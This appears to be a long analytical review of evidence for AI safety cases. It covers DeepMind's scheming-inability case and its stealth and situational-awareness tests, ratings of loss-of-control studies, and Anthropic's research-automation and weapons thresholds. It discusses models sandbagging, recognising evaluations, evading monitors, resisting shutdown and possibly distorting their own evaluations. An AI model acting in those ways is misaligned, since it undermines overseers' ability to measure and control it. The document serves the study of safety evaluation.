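*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting format to organise that information. It covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Software fills in much of each card from existing records, flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported the result and whether it is comparable with others. Other formats, such as STREAM and Audit Cards, cover some of the same topics.

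When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

A reviewer who does not know the prompt or the reasoning settings cannot conclude that poor elicitation is unlikely. But even a complete card does not show that elicitation was good or that the suite measures the ability. The format also lets evaluators leave fields blank, so a reviewer of a safety case would have to insist that they fill in the ones that matter for the claim.

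### Whether behavioural tests can ever be enough

The critics' most demanding standard comes from older safety-critical industries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method of black-box testing, in which testers observe only what a system does, can show this on its own.

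A developer could not run enough tests to meet the target. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion independent runs without a success. At $168 per run, the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, those runs would cost about $500 billion. They would still address only chance, the smallest of the four causes in the worked example.

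The standard applies to the whole risk, however, so an inability claim does not always have to meet it by itself. Attackers must also choose to use the model, get past its safeguards and defeat their target's defences. The one-in-a-billion objection is decisive only if the developer relies on inability alone to argue that a catastrophe will not happen.

Barnett and Thiergart object that failed tests set no upper bound on ability, and this applies at any level of risk. They add that a system may narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task and then learn what it was missing from material in its prompt. For human misuse, evaluators have an advantage over attackers if attackers can't retrain the model. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, so the claim that the model lacks the ability depends on the developer's security. Mahran proved that behavioural tests fail altogether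 if a model conceals its ability perfectly.

Relying on one kind of evidence is also a problem. Traditional safety cases combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and the reasons behind a design. Engineers can explain why a valve will close, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that machine learning systems may lack the structure needed for such explanations.

A score far below the danger threshold is convincing only after evaluators have tried changes like the new scaffolds for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders can reasonably argue that a wide margin makes each cause of a false failure less likely. If a model scores 2 and the threshold is 15, an able model would have to fail at least 13 exercises because of poor testing. But the new scaffolds raised those two models' scores by even more than that.

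Varied evidence can help more than further testing of the same kind. In the 2025 method by Bloomfield and Rushby, if one type of evidence gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent type gives 90%, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the reviewer is only 90% sure that the two types are independent and sufficient, confidence falls to 89.5%. For an inability claim, a developer could combine failed tests with training on demonstrations, examination of the model's internal activity and trials with human participants. It would then have to show that these methods do not share a weakness, such as the model being able to conceal its ability in all of them.

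The defenders' third answer is that the standard should match the stakes. Aviation and car makers already require more rigorous evidence for more dangerous components, although no equivalent standard exists for frontier AI. A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby use shows why the stakes matter:

overall risk = P(claim is right) × risk if it is right + P(claim is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

In the best case from the worked example, the claim has an 84% chance of being right. Suppose the yearly risk of a major blackout is one in a million if the claim is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 620, and nearly all of it comes from the 16% chance that the claim is wrong. The same 16% chance might be acceptable if the worst outcome were a defaced website.

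In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that cyber misuse of the models available then was still towards the lower end of criticality, where an inability argument might be enough. That assumption no longer holds for the leading models, because OpenAI has judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

They also calculated that a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven components would need 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence overall. They caution that this result depends on the structure of the argument, in which the components were independent and all had to hold.

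The critics have the stronger argument about severe harms. To move a reviewer from even odds to 99% confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, a failed test suite needs a likelihood ratio of 99, so no more than about one in 100 systems with the ability could fail it. Nobody has shown that a suite for a dangerous ability is that good. Behavioural tests can be enough for smaller harms, or for a model so weak that the reviewer had little reason to suspect the ability. For anything more serious, they can support a safety case, but it also needs other evidence.

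### What the reviewer can decide

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an assessor finish with a "sentencing statement" that the system is safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. In it, the assessor should also explain which doubts they explored and what evidence could disprove the conclusion. A reviewer of an inability claim has four practical choices.

The reviewer can accept the claim if the evidence is strong enough for the stakes and only small doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby would not accept any doubt above the agreed threshold of concern. Doubts below it are tolerable if there are few of them. Ten might be acceptable but 100 would not, so the reviewer should count them together. The acceptance should expire on the retest date.

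When the evidence is good but covers less than the claim does, the quickest remedy is to narrow the claim. If the developer tested the power-grid model without web search, the claim could be limited to customers who do not have web search. The developer would then have to release the product without web search and prevent customers from adding it. Otherwise the narrower claim, though true, would not apply to the product as customers could use it.

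If the claim might hold but one weakness accounts for most of the doubt, the reviewer can ask for specific evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how likely they are to be correct, how much they would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve them. In the worked example, a test of the full product might cut the deployment cause from 0.2 to 0.05 and raise the ratio to 2.25, which no number of repeated runs could achieve. The reviewer should say in advance which results would change the verdict.

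Sometimes the missing item is more basic. DeepMind, for example, did not publish a description of the system. Its reviewers write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the description.

Finally, the reviewer can require a different safety argument. In the blackout example, suppose safeguards cut the risk from an able system from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The overall risk then falls from about one in 620 to about one in 60,000, even though the evidence of inability is unchanged. The developer would need separate evidence that the safeguards work, and that evidence should not assume the model is too weak to defeat them.

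The larger power-grid model needs this kind of argument, since its score of 11 is well above the pass mark.

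## Two published reviews that scored this kind of evidence

Two groups of researchers have graded the evidence for Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. One group reviewed the whole safety case in April 2026. The other scored DeepMind's evaluations and 18 other studies in October 2026. The two groups judged DeepMind's stealth tests similarly but its situational awareness tests very differently.

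### DeepMind's argument

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. This is the reviewers' account, and DeepMind might describe some of it differently.

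In the published summary of its paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (2025), DeepMind is more cautious than in the headline claim, writing that a model that fails the evaluations "very likely isn't capable of successfully scheming in deployment". But it still infers directly from failure on the tests that the model lacks the ability in deployment.

Since the model would need both abilities, DeepMind only has to be right about one of the two inabilities. Suppose a reader is 65% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that at least one inability holds is 1 − 0.35 × 0.35, or about 88%. But DeepMind supported both with the same kind of test, so a single problem, such as sandbagging, could undermine both. If the doubts overlap completely, the probability stays at 65%. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue for both inabilities, not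 just one or the other.

### The grades for stealth

The reviewers graded three claims about each ability, according to how much better the evidence fitted the claim than its opposite.

| Test | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | **Moderate**: the tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | **Weak**: a model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness |
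| Benchmark performance | **Moderate**: the model does worse on the tasks than humans | **Moderate**: the model fails the tasks |
| Transfer (the strong claim) | **Weak**: the model lacks top human-level stealth | **Weak**: the model lacks sufficient situational awareness |

The five stealth tasks broadly involve concealing an action from start to finish, getting past an automated monitor, pursuing a long strategic goal, dealing with patterns of oversight, and influencing a person's decision. The reviewers gave substantial weight only to the concealment and monitoring tasks. A model with excellent stealth should have done much better on these than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

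The reviewers gave the strategic task less weight because a model could fail it by planning poorly or not exploring. The task about influencing a decision measures persuasion at least as much as stealth. The reviewers judged that the results on this task and the oversight task were not much more likely if the model lacked stealth than under other explanations.

Elsewhere in the review, the reviewers went further and counted the same two tasks as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In the persuasion task, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. A follow-up paper adds that the comparison with humans gives the opposite result on two of the five tasks.

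This makes the moderate grade for performance look generous if the claim is that the model did worse than humans on the whole suite. The grade is easier to defend for the concealment and monitoring tasks alone, but then it depends on two tasks and on human baselines that DeepMind itself called few and noisy.

The strong claim received only a weak grade because the failures have other plausible explanations. The tasks may be too narrow, or Gemini may have failed them for reasons unrelated to stealth. It might also do better with the tools and memory of a deployed system.

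### The grades for situational awareness

In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model has to notice that a setting is stopping it from finishing its work and change it. The other two involve a broken tool and information in a log. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

That makes a large difference to the strength of the evidence. If each independent test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven tests would have a combined ratio of about 86, but three would have a combined ratio of only about 3.4.

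The suite also leaves out much of the ability. DeepMind divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to achieve something, and looking for new information. The tasks mostly test whether a model will remove an obstacle in one kind of environment. DeepMind did not define how much awareness counts as "basic", so nobody can check whether the suite covers that level. Each test takes place in a single session, whereas a deployed model might learn about its situation over many sessions.

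The evaluations cannot distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it but doesn't act on it. This is a particular problem for sandbagging, because a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and deliberately fail it. If DeepMind rules out sandbagging on the grounds that the model lacked awareness, it assumes what the tests were supposed to prove. The reviewers offered no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, but found that DeepMind had taken no steps to rule it out.

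The failures still give moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably find and remove hidden obstacles of this kind.

### One test, two questions

The reviewers graded construct validity by asking a different question about each ability. For stealth, they asked whether the tasks reflect the ability. For situational awareness, they asked whether a model that fails the tasks must lack the ability, which is much harder to establish. A spelling test reflects a skill that novelists use, but someone who fails it may still be able to write a novel.

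The mismatch probably began in DeepMind's own argument, since the reviewers were grading its claims. It seems to have affected the grades. The reviewers wrote that failing the stealth suite does not strongly establish that a model lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. If they had graded that claim, they would probably have called the support weak. The awareness suite might have received a better grade on the easier question, although its narrow coverage would still have counted against it.

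The table is therefore poor evidence that DeepMind's stealth suite is better than its awareness suite. The harder wording also counts the same doubt twice. If failing the tasks implied a lack of awareness, and the model failed them, the strong claim would follow. So if the first step is graded weak, the strong claim can hardly be graded higher. The grades for the strong claims are comparable, because the wording is nearly the same for both abilities.

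### Whether harm requires both abilities

DeepMind's argument also assumes that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, so better grades alone would not have established its claim. DeepMind said there was "expert consensus" that a model needs basic situational awareness, and cited two sources. The reviewers found that one, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the need for some awareness but does not specify how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require none.

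The stealth requirement depends on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that asserted the analogy.

They also described three scenarios in which employees mistakenly give a model too much access or trust. The model could cause harm in these scenarios without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help. The scenarios are a strong objection to DeepMind's headline claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about scheming, because the harm can come from an ordinary error.

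The safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind would spend that time trying to improve some of the abilities the model was said to lack, since planning and an understanding of context make a product more useful.

### How far to trust the April review

The six reviewers had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. Only two graded the evidence, and the paper does not report how often they disagreed. The reviewers found the grades of little direct use, but their reasons are detailed enough for a reader to check.

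The reviewers' contact with DeepMind was limited to clarifying the main claim before the project and inviting comments on a draft near the end. They could not tell whether DeepMind had an unpublished hazard analysis or system description, so their findings about missing documents apply only to the public case. DeepMind had published the evaluations, but the reviewers do not list rerunning them among their steps. They judged the task design and the reported results, and could not have found a broken task or a better scaffold that way.

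The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Safety engineers recommend this attitude because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. This aim may explain why the reviewers judged two of the stealth tasks more harshly in their counter-argument than in their grading. Some of their other criticisms concern departures from a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop.

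A more serious question is whether the reviewers applied the right standard. They judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision but could not establish that DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its test results, cites the safety case, but in its later safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. In the summary of its paper, DeepMind says it is demonstrating how such a case can be made, which suggests the case was research. But it also says there that developers should rule out harm from scheming before deployment, so it was reasonable to ask whether the case could do this.

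If the case was only research, the missing risk targets and hazard analysis are much less troubling. The evidence grades would hardly change, though, because the reason for publishing a result does not affect how well a failed test distinguishes a model that has the ability from one that lacks it.

### What the follow-up did with the inability argument

In August 2026, Bloomfield and Stephen Barrett, who led the April review, returned to DeepMind's argument with four new colleagues. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. They tried to use DeepMind's safety case as part of RobotCorp's, as a car maker might rely on its brake supplier's safety case.

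DeepMind's claim was a poor fit for RobotCorp because it assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. It also covered only severe harm, while RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss of more than $10 million.

The team kept the inability argument only to add confidence, as one of three "legs". The other two were physical limits on the robots and checks on code before it entered the product. They did not develop the part of the inability leg that would use Gemini's test results, and they expect to remove the whole leg from a later version. They admitted that keeping an argument they had described as flawed was somewhat incoherent.

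Their list of 18 defeaters includes 11 against the inability leg, none of them resolved. They rated three of these as highly serious:

- The model might recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour.
- The claims about stealth and situational awareness both rely on the same method of testing.
- Tools, memory and accumulated information might give the deployed model stealth that it lacked in the tests.

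They also withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people, because it included no measurable quantity. They proposed instead to measure what share of planted harmful code changes the checks would catch.

The follow-up has the same lead author and reuses the April grades, so it does not independently confirm them. It also does not establish that RobotCorp's controls would work. The team had not yet gathered the evidence for the code checks, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to fund more work on the controls.

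The team still thought a genuine inability argument would be very useful to customers, because it would hold whatever oversight the customers had. But they doubted that developers could still make one for the most capable systems.

### Nineteen studies scored by one rule

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach, assessing 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs to score.

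Three of the authors independently rated each pair on construct validity, content validity and external validity, adapting the framework from *Measurement to Meaning*. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They then applied these rules:

- If any of the three scores is insufficient, the study's evidence is speculative.
- If at least two scores are reasonable and none is insufficient, the study makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way its results point.
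- If most scores are cautionary and none is insufficient, the study makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

A property as a whole is rated highly plausible or implausible only if at least one study reaches that level and no other study points even weakly the other way. It is rated speculative if all the studies are speculative or the evidence is about evenly split.

The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. "Highly implausible" means that relatively good evidence counts against a property, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the property is very unlikely.

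| Property | Studies | Judgement | With stricter raters | With more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
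| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

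External validity was the most consistent weakness. It was rated cautionary for 24 of the 25 pairs and insufficient for the other, so a study could reach the "highly" level only with reasonable scores for both construct and content validity. Seven pairs had reasonable construct validity, but only one of them, DeepMind's study and situational awareness, also had reasonable content validity. It was the only pair to meet the thresholds for a strong finding in either direction.

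Two of the three raters found the construct validity of DeepMind's study reasonable, and two found its content validity reasonable. If one of those ratings had been cautionary instead, the study would have made situational awareness only weakly implausible.

The raters were unanimous on 60% of the 75 scores. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.24 out of 1. This measure understates agreement when most ratings fall into one category, and nearly 79% of the individual ratings here were "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. The raters also saw some of the same AI-generated lists of possible problems, which may have increased their agreement.

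With stricter raters, the verdict weakens for most properties but, oddly, strengthens for situational awareness, from weakly to highly implausible. Under the scoring rules, this can happen only if stricter raters discount the studies that found awareness and still give two reasonable scores to a study that found none. That study is most likely DeepMind's, but it already depends on two narrow votes. If stricter raters marked it down as well, no study would support the "highly implausible" verdict.

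Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025 and chose them partly for their influence. They think this probably favoured striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour over negative results. The systems in the studies are also old now, and newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra show more signs of recognising evaluations.

### Why the same study received two verdicts

The October assessment does not cite the April review, so the two groups appear to have judged DeepMind's study separately.

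| | Barrett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in question | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness in deployment | Near-future AI is capable of situational awareness |
| Do the tasks measure awareness? | Weak support | Reasonable, by two votes to one |
| Do they cover it? | Poorly: nine of eleven share one pattern | Reasonable, by two votes to one |
| Are the low scores robust? | Moderate support | No separate score |
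| Do the results apply beyond the tests? | Weak support | Proceed with caution, unanimously |
| Verdict on situational awareness | Weak support for inability | Awareness is highly implausible |
| Verdict on stealth | Weak support for inability | Strategic deception is weakly implausible |

The groups agree about stealth, and both doubt that the awareness results apply beyond the tests. They disagree about awareness partly because they combine their scores differently. Uuk and colleagues let two reasonable scores outweigh a cautionary one. A safety case cannot do that, because its strong claim needs every link to hold. If Uuk and colleagues had used each study's lowest score instead of the majority, they would have rated situational awareness only weakly implausible based on DeepMind's study, close to the April verdict.

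The scoring rule explains only part of the difference between the two reviews, because the groups also disagree about the tasks. The October raters found that the suite covered situational awareness reasonably well, although their own criteria require it to cover several aspects of the ability. The April reviewers went through the tasks and found that most repeated a single idea. Their view of coverage is more convincing because they give specific reasons that a reader can check, while the October paper offers mainly a score and a short general judgement.

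The October raters may have been impressed by a strength of DeepMind's study that matters less for a negative finding. Several of the other awareness studies could not show whether a model understood its situation or had memorised facts and familiar test questions. Uuk and colleagues credit DeepMind's study with addressing this problem. But memorisation raises scores, so ruling it out does little to strengthen the evidence that a model which fails the test lacks the ability. The October scoring criteria are the same for positive and negative findings.

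Uuk and colleagues also argue that failure in DeepMind's constrained environment weakens the case that models have the ability in less constrained settings. But the environment lacked the memory and accumulated information that could help a deployed model understand its situation, so a model might do better with fewer constraints.

The April grade is the better guide for a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability. DeepMind's study may well be the strongest of the six on situational awareness, as the October assessment found, but still give only weak support to a claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro in everyday use at Google.

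## Claims made by developers in 2026

DeepMind could cite tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. But by February 2026, leading models were passing many of the tests that developers had built to rule out dangerous abilities, so developers needed other evidence to claim that a model lacked them. Anthropic asked its own staff whether a model could automate research, and it asked biologists and other specialists whether a model could help create new weapons.

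### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic was concerned that such a model might speed up AI development until nobody could assess or reduce the risks in time. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, meaning that it scored too high for them to rule the ability out. In one test, the model sped up low-level machine-learning code 427-fold, well above the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

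Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether, after three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It concluded that they had either applied an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported the final result as 0 of 16.

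There were good reasons to question those five answers. Some of the same people had also said the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Staff complained that it overlooked simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. These complaints are more useful to a reviewer than the count because they describe skills that a researcher needs and the model lacked.

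Anthropic did not present the evidence as strong. It said the model was in a "gray zone" and expected near-future models to cross the threshold. As a precaution, it also followed the policy's requirement for models above the threshold and prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

### What METR found wrong

By May 2026, Anthropic was claiming that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed the argument that month, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

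One serious problem was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though a 40% risk is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording also encouraged reassuring answers, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the eleven reassuring answers had also come from people who misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

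The published count was also wrong, because one of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that a missing answer does not count as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it prepared a second version of its review that assumed the correction, and it reached the same verdict in both versions.

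The survey was weakest on construct validity, because a model can accelerate AI research dangerously without being able to replace an entry-level researcher. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction of the research. No job would be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for research in every other field. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

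The small sample was a lesser problem. If the 16 employees were a random sample of technical staff, their first answers would be compatible with anywhere from 14% to 56% of staff thinking the model could do the job within three months. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would not show whether employees are good judges of the question. METR's randomised trials of software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately report how AI affects their work, and it especially doubted that they could predict what better elicitation would achieve with a model they had barely used. The 427-fold speed-up illustrates the difficulty of such predictions, because it came from an experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's performance.

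The survey was better on transfer than most test suites because the employees judged the model in the kind of work the claim was about, with the company's real code and tools. But their forecast covered only three months, which had ended by about the time METR published its review.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it. A misaligned model could have used that access to distort its own results. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but the risk will grow as developers hand more of their testing to AI models.

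### Right conclusion, wrong evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR (2026) had given a similar reason for accepting the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report, although it considered several of the report's supporting claims weak.

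The lack of reports in the months after release is better evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot replace researchers than it would be for cyberattacks. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research, they can do it openly, and Anthropic's safeguards are not designed to prevent it. If Opus 4.6 had been able to replace researchers, somebody would probably have announced it. However, this evidence becomes available only after release, so it could reassure METR in May but could not help Anthropic decide in February whether to release the model.

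Outside tests may not provide the missing evidence for much longer either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### From "not yet" to "met"

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can meet the automated research threshold in the current version of Anthropic's policy, which previously depended only on replacing people. The first requires a model that could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The second applies if Anthropic either observes or expects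 this acceleration.

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

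The public statement was therefore accurate, but it concealed how small the margin was. A gap of 0.03 means very little when nobody can measure the quantity to the nearest tenth. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

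METR spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the uncertainty in this estimate. The speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

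These results neither establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold nor support a claim that it had not. Anthropic could show that the speed-up was below two only if the whole plausible range were below two. Transfer is also uncertain, because performance may improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on the messier work that researchers do. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

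Anthropic's position changed in just over two weeks. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

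A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the system card covers a single model and the November determination covers the direction of the company's research. Still, the determination is hard to check. As Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted.

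There is still a good argument for acting on expectations. Benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. A false alarm would also do less harm than missing a real increase in pace. If Anthropic wrongly expects a faster pace, it will introduce precautions such as closer monitoring of its own research earlier than necessary.

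Some observers think the wait was already too long. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, and she was writing in November, so their views do not necessarily conflict.

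Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress, which depends on both computing power and better algorithms. Without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements come first. This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

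A reviewer should be careful with that agreement. In the February survey, the median employee estimated that they worked twice as fast, a productivity gain of 100%. If staff judged their own productivity poorly when the answers were reassuring, they may still do so now that the answers are alarming.

Experts outside the company have not been reliable forecasters either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

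METR's objection in May about partial automation turned out to be well founded. Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress although its newest model still did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Even a perfect survey showing that no model could take over an entry-level job would not have revealed that the threshold had been met.

### Expert judgement about novel weapons

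Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached it. The higher one covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to create new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, and it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November.

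By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against a similar threshold in February, the evidence for such judgements had already shifted from automated tests to people. The model scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for human experts. It was also the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic says of another of its biology tests that a model with a low score would probably be unable to help create new weapons, but that nobody knows what a high score implies. Such a test can therefore support a claim of inability only when the model does badly.

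The human evidence for Opus 4.6 came from trials and from red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote research plans, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model directly found it fast at summarising research and producing ideas, but overconfident, prone to inventing citations, and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

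In another trial, specialists used the model to write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the difficulties people would face in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect the verdict. But if people using a later model averaged 3, that would be a warning sign under the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the change, and reviewers should ask for results against both thresholds.

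The comparison between models in this trial is also unreliable. People using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors (5.6), but they had four days for the task instead of three, which may explain the difference.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold, but they criticized how heavily the company relied on a few people. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

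A small panel of experts can easily miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has the ability, but only one expert in four would ask the questions that bring it out. If the experts work independently, three of them will all miss it 42% of the time, while ten will all miss it about 6% of the time. Experts who share a background or a way of using the model would be more likely to all miss it.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not found the model's best performance on one automated biology task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, but the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Those tokens would cost about $50 at list price, while two to three hours of a research scientist's time would cost Anthropic roughly $300 to $750. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the limit or show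 how the score changes with more computation. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it gave outsiders early access to check other risks.

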